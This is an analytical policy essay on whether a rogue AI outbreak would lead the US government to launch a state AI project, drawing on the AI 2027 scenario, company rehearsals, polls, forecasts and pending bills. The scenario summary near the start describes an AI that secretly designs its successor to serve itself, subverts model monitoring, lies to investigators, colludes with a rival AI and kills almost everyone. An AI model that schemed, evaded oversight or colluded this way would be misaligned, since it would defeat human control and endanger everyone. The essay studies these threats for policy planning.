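The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust because nothing bad seems to happen. China, now three months behind, offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. American and Chinese AI systems later make a deal with each other, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

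In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies and get contradictory lies, so the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice any serious plotting. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and the United States loses its lead.

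The president now turns to the plan for pooling computing power, using the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down AGI work at the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The sale raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The heads of the five companies agree not to sue and accept token payments in return for a place in the merged project. The result is close to a centralised project, although executives share control with officials.

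Since the Act no longer allows requisitioning, the plan would depend heavily on that consent. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that resistance from the chief executives would create "a huge political and legal nightmare". They also assume that one company leads its rivals by three to nine months. If several labs were equally advanced, each would have more to lose by giving up its computers.

In this ending, the misaligned AI prompts the slowdown, but the merger is a response to competition with China. China starts merging its own labs in mid-2026, over a year before the leak, because it fears falling behind. *AI 2027* therefore presents state takeover mainly as a way to win the race, even after a crisis about controlling AI.

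The two endings have different safety provisions:

| Area | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Joint committee of officials and company leaders | Larger joint committee, with five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president |
| Correcting the model | Revised rules and a little retraining | Agent-4 shut down, and new models trained to reason in readable English |
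| Monitoring | Older models watch newer ones, but Agent-5 subverts the system | Researchers read the models' reasoning and use an AI lie detector |
| Safety staff | The existing small team | Several dozen outside experts, later hundreds |
| Limits on the people in charge | None described | The full committee approves changes to the models' rules, and members can read one another's exchanges with the models |
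| Safety case | Shows that Agent-5 refuses criminals' requests, but not that it is loyal to people | Written mostly by AI systems for the first superintelligent model |

The committee is based on a contract between the government and the company, and Congress has no control over it. The vote also shows that the decision rule matters, since six votes out of ten would not have been enough to restart Agent-4 after a pause under Hastings-Woodhouse's two-thirds rule.

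Even the slower project soon speeds up, and by February 2028 the president has chosen to race for a decisive victory over China. Two months later the project builds a superintelligence, although some researchers beg for more time. The company then releases a smaller version with secret instructions to improve the public's opinion of AI. Humanity survives in this ending because the new training method works and the Chinese and American systems agree on a treaty that suits both countries. The committee and the merger would not have been enough if the training method had failed.

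The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. The same leak leads to opposite votes in the two endings, so the scenario gives no reason to expect one decision over the other. It is most useful for identifying decisions a real government would face, such as who gets a vote and what evidence is enough to stop the work.

### Rehearsals at the AI companies

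In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expected a cyberattack, most likely one that cut off access to banking, the internet, power or water, and expected the public and politicians to turn on the companies afterwards.

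Curi writes that the trigger could be a swarm of rogue agents breaking out of a company's internal testing environment, or a person finding an unexpected way to misuse an already available model. As a small example of misuse, she cites a recent campaign against South Korean financial firms. A hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding somewhere to sell it.

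Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months (between April and October 2027). Amodei had published a similar forecast the previous month, so the insiders may have been repeating a view already common in the industry. Security specialists are less united. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

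The companies' planners assumed that Democrats would win the midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI after a disaster. They also saw reasons a crackdown might fail. Members of Congress might not understand the technology, and a sudden halt to data-centre construction could damage a fragile economy. People could also keep using the many powerful models they had already downloaded.

The companies put much of their effort into educating members of Congress. Executives told themselves that regulation had no chance of passing in October, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to once the first catastrophe made regulation possible. Curi doesn't name a bill that the companies collectively want. The proposals she lists (a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a mandatory kill switch) would all restrain AI. Experts doubt that anyone could turn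 off every AI system.

OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" covering a range of scenarios, but said it did not consider those scenarios inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi relies largely on unnamed insiders and does not say how many rehearsals took place or what the participants decided. The account is good evidence that the companies expect a political backlash, but it provides little evidence about whether they could help the government stop an outbreak, as RAND's players wanted them to.

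## Whether a rogue AI outbreak would start a state project

No government has yet faced AI systems that nobody controls. The evidence on how one would respond comes from war games and company rehearsals, which show what people expect to do after an outbreak of rogue AI, and from the past programs and proposals of governments that were alarmed by something else.

| Case | Who asked for it | Trigger | State money and power | Safety provisions |
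|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Émigré scientists, then Vannevar Bush | Fear of a German bomb, then war | $2.2 billion, Army command, top priority for supplies | Strict secrecy, few accident rules until people died |
| Apollo | NASA planners | Gagarin's flight, the Bay of Pigs | $19.4 billion, DX rating | Quarantine rules, outside safety panel after the 1967 fire |
| Operation Warp Speed | Federal health officials | COVID-19 | About $13 billion by the end of 2020, priority ratings | FDA authorisation |
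| 2024 commission proposal | Michael Kuiken | None | None | None |
| Stargate | OpenAI and its partners | None | Faster permits, federal help with sites and exports | None |
| Genesis Mission | Trump administration | None | Over $5 billion pledged, partly in kind; no power over labs | Security and vetting rules |
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | AI companies, then Trump | Break-ins by AI agents | No known budget, no legal duties | None that bind |
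| Sanders's wealth fund | Bernie Sanders | None | Half the shares of large AI companies, if Congress agreed | Commission with a duty to promote public safety |

### Five conditions for a state project

Only the three historical programs received large-scale funding, and they had five things in common. A plan was ready, or became ready before the large funding arrived. The government could blame an outsider. Engineers could build a remedy. Private firms would not have supplied that remedy on their own, since a Moon landing, for example, had no commercial market. Finally, the president wanted the program; Eisenhower had turned down much the same lunar plan that Kennedy adopted.

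The five conditions are drawn from only three successes, so they are a useful checklist at most and don't establish a general rule of politics. The commission's proposal for an AGI race suggests that the checklist is useful. The proposal had an outsider in China, but it had no detailed plan, companies were already trying to build what it asked for, and the new president did not take it up. In April 2025, bettors on Manifold's play-money market *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* gave a 4% chance of funding by the end of June, and Congress provided none.

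Three of the conditions depend more on the federal government than on the outbreak, and in December 2026 none of them is fully met. No federal agency is publicly known to have a cost estimate and schedule for a state AI project, as NASA had for the Moon landing by early 1961. Companies already spend a share of GDP on AI several times larger than Apollo's, but they have much less reason to pay for protecting other people's power stations and banks. An outbreak would therefore make a better case for a state cyber defence program than for a state project to build AGI.

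President Trump wants the country to lead the world in AI but has shown little interest in having the government build it. A federal website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence", a term the administration uses loosely. It says that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards, and it presents the Genesis Mission as the flagship program. The administration plans to win this race through American companies. Trump could change his mind if he became frightened, and his negotiations over company shares show that he doesn't object to state involvement on principle.

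### Three versions of an outbreak

Suppose AI agents being tested break into a payments company on a Friday and their developer shuts them down by Monday. The country has already had several containment breaches like this. The federal government responded in 2026 with a voluntary accord, two task forces and some inquiries. Another breach of that size would most likely lead to no lasting change, or at most to a law requiring labs to report such events.

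Most of those who wanted to use the July attack to redirect AI did not ask for a state race to AGI. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the industry to slow down. The column itself proposes that developers spend at least 75% of their computing power on customers and researchers, and that Trump aim the Genesis Mission at curing cancer before his term ends. This would apply an existing program to a new problem, but it would move the program away from AGI.

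The 2026 response is weak evidence of how the government would respond to a worse outbreak. The 2026 attacks caused no mass harm, and a president who can dismiss a break-in at a software company as minor could not do the same if people had died. The response also came from a single administration, while both parties were campaigning for the midterms.

Suppose copies of a US lab's agents spread through the systems that clear bank payments, and millions of people cannot use their accounts for three weeks. Investigators trace the agents to the lab. This would be a focusing event in Thomas Birkland's full sense, because everyone would learn of it at the same time and feel its effects. But there would be no outsider to blame. The government could build better defences for the banks, but it would more urgently need to find the copies and stop the lab from producing more.

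In July 2026, members of both parties backed a bill on emergency shutdowns of AI models, according to APN, a Russian news agency. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to switch off or restrict a model after a loss of control that killed at least ten people or did more than $100 million in damage. The department could also act if a model tried to hide its shutdown mechanism from people. A three-week banking outage would pass the damage threshold almost immediately.

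A temporary government takeover of the lab is also plausible in this version, because its engineers would know the model better than anyone in government and officials would want to direct them. The Defense Production Act would be little help, but a company facing ruin might well agree to a takeover. If the company then collapsed, the situation would be close to the market failure in which Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories under democratic control.

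The lasting result would more likely be regulation. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, counted at least 54 Democratic seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, with two Senate and 25 House races undecided. Even if the party won all of those races, it would fall short of the 67 Senate and 290 House votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. It would need Republican votes, which it might get after an outage on this scale.

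In the last version, copies of an agent are running in Chinese data centres and Beijing refuses to shut them down, or US intelligence concludes that China released them. China's involvement makes the case for a state build-up much stronger, because the president could describe the program as defence against an enemy and Congress would find it hard to refuse the money. The government would probably start with large contracts and priority orders for the existing labs, since merging them would take too long in an emergency.

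A president could start a state project in the mistaken belief that China had caused the outbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face announced the attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. If an outbreak had closed the banks, four days would be long enough for a president to blame China. A lab that suspected its own agents would have little incentive to correct him quickly.

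| Condition for a build-up | Breach stopped within days | Long outage traced to a US lab | Outbreak blamed on a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan is ready | In outline | In outline | In outline |
| An outsider is to blame | No | No | Yes |
| A remedy can be built | Hardly needed | Yes for defences, no for rogue copies already loose | Yes for defences, and perhaps for a lead over the rival |
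| Firms won't supply it unprompted | No | Only protection for others | Only protection for others |
| The president wants it | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Likelier response | No lasting change, or a reporting duty | Regulation, perhaps after a takeover to restrain the lab | State build-up |

### The arguments a president would hear

A president considering a build-up would hear that only AI can defend against AI. Human administrators could not keep up with thousands of agents that look for a new vulnerability whenever someone fixes one. APN reports that American AI models refused to help fight OpenAI's agents in July. If that is right, commercial safeguards can hinder defenders during an emergency, and a government with its own model could decide when to lift them. The government could instead contract with a lab for an unrestricted model, which would be far cheaper than building one, but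 it might then depend on the company that had caused the outbreak.

Fear of falling behind would add to the pressure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September, in which most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. These wishes conflict unless China slows down too. A state project would seem to satisfy both wishes, because the president could halt the private labs and continue the work at a guarded site. This is probably the best argument for a build-up after an outbreak.

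The security argument for a state project would also be more persuasive than it was in 2024. OpenAI failed to keep its agents inside a test environment. A government could require test sites to have no internet connection, though it could impose the same rule on private companies.

Opponents would reply that AI had caused the disaster, so developing it faster would be an odd response. Guarding the site would not make the next model follow instructions, and a rushed project would have less time to test whether it did. Opponents could also point out that the country already has the chips and researchers, so the state would mostly be taking them from companies and their customers, some of whom might need them for their own defence.

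Public opinion favors the opponents for now. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. About half of Republicans thought development was too fast, so Trump could not treat this as only a Democratic complaint.

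Other polls had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. In a September survey by Politico, 48% wanted to pause work on more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That opposition could be an obstacle to a state project, which would need a great many data centres. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems.

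None of these results concerns a government project to build AI, and they come from an election campaign when rogue agents had not yet seriously harmed anyone. Separate polls show support for public ownership. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 12 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that 69% supported moving half of the companies' stock into a public fund. In a September poll of Democratic voters, supporters of public ownership and operation of AI clearly outnumbered opponents, according to People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), an advocacy group's account of a poll its author commissioned. The public might therefore accept a government takeover of AI companies more readily than a government race to build AI.

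Some politicians have already called for restraint. In late November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Wang had co-written the 2025 proposal to deter rival AI projects by sabotage, so his warning could as easily have prompted calls for a stronger national effort.

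The objections mostly defeat the case for a state race to AGI, but not the case for better cyber defence. The case for a race would become politically strong only if the public blamed a rival for the outbreak, and even then the state could lose control of the new project.

### What forecasters expected

The most careful forecast of a state project comes from a workshop held before the attack. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts about AIR-10, an AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. The participants estimated how likely the US government was to have led the project if an American developer were the first to build such a system, by 2035. The government counted as leading the project only if it decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

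On average, participants put the chance that a rogue AI outbreak would start a state project at 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. They considered a government-led consortium the most likely form, at 14%. They gave 4% to nationalising a company partway through the work and 3% to compelling one by law. Experts gave a state project a higher chance than forecasters did, at 40% compared with 28%.

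Their reasons are more relevant to an outbreak than their percentages. Five of the eleven thought the government would be more likely to compel a company if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Only one suggested that a sudden disaster might lead to nationalisation. Another replied that officials would probably know about progress inside the labs and so would not be surprised. The July attack weakens that reply because it surprised even OpenAI. But the group's emphasis on foreign rivals fits the historical record and supports the view that an outbreak would lead to a build-up mainly if people blamed another state.

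Online forecasts vary widely, partly because they define a state project differently. In November 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus estimated a 20% chance that the US government would take control of a US AI company before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). A month earlier, 89 forecasters on the same site had answered Anthony's question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) with an estimated date of 22 November 2027. The two forecasts are compatible only if many people expected the government to fund a project without taking control.

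In April 2026, Manifold's market *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* stood at 42% for 2027 and 77% for 2030. It counts any single government project of $10 billion or more in either country. So few people had bet on it that these odds mean very little. Forecasters thought even a legal veto was unlikely. In June 2025, 18 of them on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the US government would have formal power to block the deployment of frontier AI before 2028.

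All these estimates predate the July attack, so they are most useful as a baseline. Even without an outbreak, forecasters tended to expect some large government AI project by the end of the decade, but they thought the US government probably would not take control of a lab or lead the work on AIR-10.

### Which safety provisions are ready

If a crisis did start a state project, the project's first safety rules would probably have been written before the crisis. A new rule needs definitions, an agency to enforce it and an agreed penalty, and experts can argue about each for months. Officials with two weeks to act would settle the funding and the chain of command first, then copy whatever safety text lawyers had already checked and promise to write the rest later.

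Operation Warp Speed fits this account well. Its main safeguard, FDA authorisation, was already law, and so was the liability shield that protected the companies. The Genesis Mission order reused existing standards for cybersecurity, classified information and exports, but no federal rule on losing control of AI agents existed for it to copy. The White House Accord closely followed an existing proposal by Dario Amodei, whose company was among those the accord was meant to restrain.

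The 2024 commission also drew on an existing tool by asking for a DX rating. According to a comment on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one reader searched the full report for "alignment", the usual word for giving AI the goals its developers intend, and found no mention of it in that sense. The Manhattan Project had few existing rules to draw on for handling plutonium, and its laboratory changed its practices after deaths.

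Apollo fits less well, because the program had eight years and could add quarantine rules along the way. Drafts help only if the people in charge want them or Congress makes them accept them. Stargate is the clearest example, because the Trump administration dropped the security and evaluation conditions that President Biden had set for AI data centres on federal land.

Some of that text now exists as bills, and Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two of them in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover internal models, including one that showed, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up AI research.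 Fist and Khan want such preparation partly because they fear a backlash would otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staff vetting, cybersecurity standards and export controls | In force for the Genesis Mission |
| Reporting of serious incidents within 72 hours | Bill |
| Reports on models used only inside a lab | Bills |
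| Government order to shut down a model after a loss of control | Bill |
| Independent board that can halt a state project | Report only |
| Right of any technician to stop a training run | Report only |
| Several keyholders for sensitive instructions to an AI | Report only, without a way to remove a compromised keyholder |
| Plan for removing rogue copies from servers abroad | Not in any of these bills or designs |
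| Limits on defensive AI released during an outbreak | Not in any of these bills or designs |

A project that began within weeks of an outbreak would therefore probably have good rules against spies and perhaps a duty to report accidents. It is much less likely that anyone, inside or outside the project, would have the legal power to block the next training run. Hastings-Woodhouse's design comes closest to giving someone that power, but the five crises her geopolitics division would prepare for do not include a rogue AI outbreak.

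The bills were written for private companies, so the emergency shutdown power might not apply to a federal project unless Congress explicitly extended the bills to cover it. Even if the power did apply, Homeland Security would have to order another part of the same administration to stop a program the president had started.
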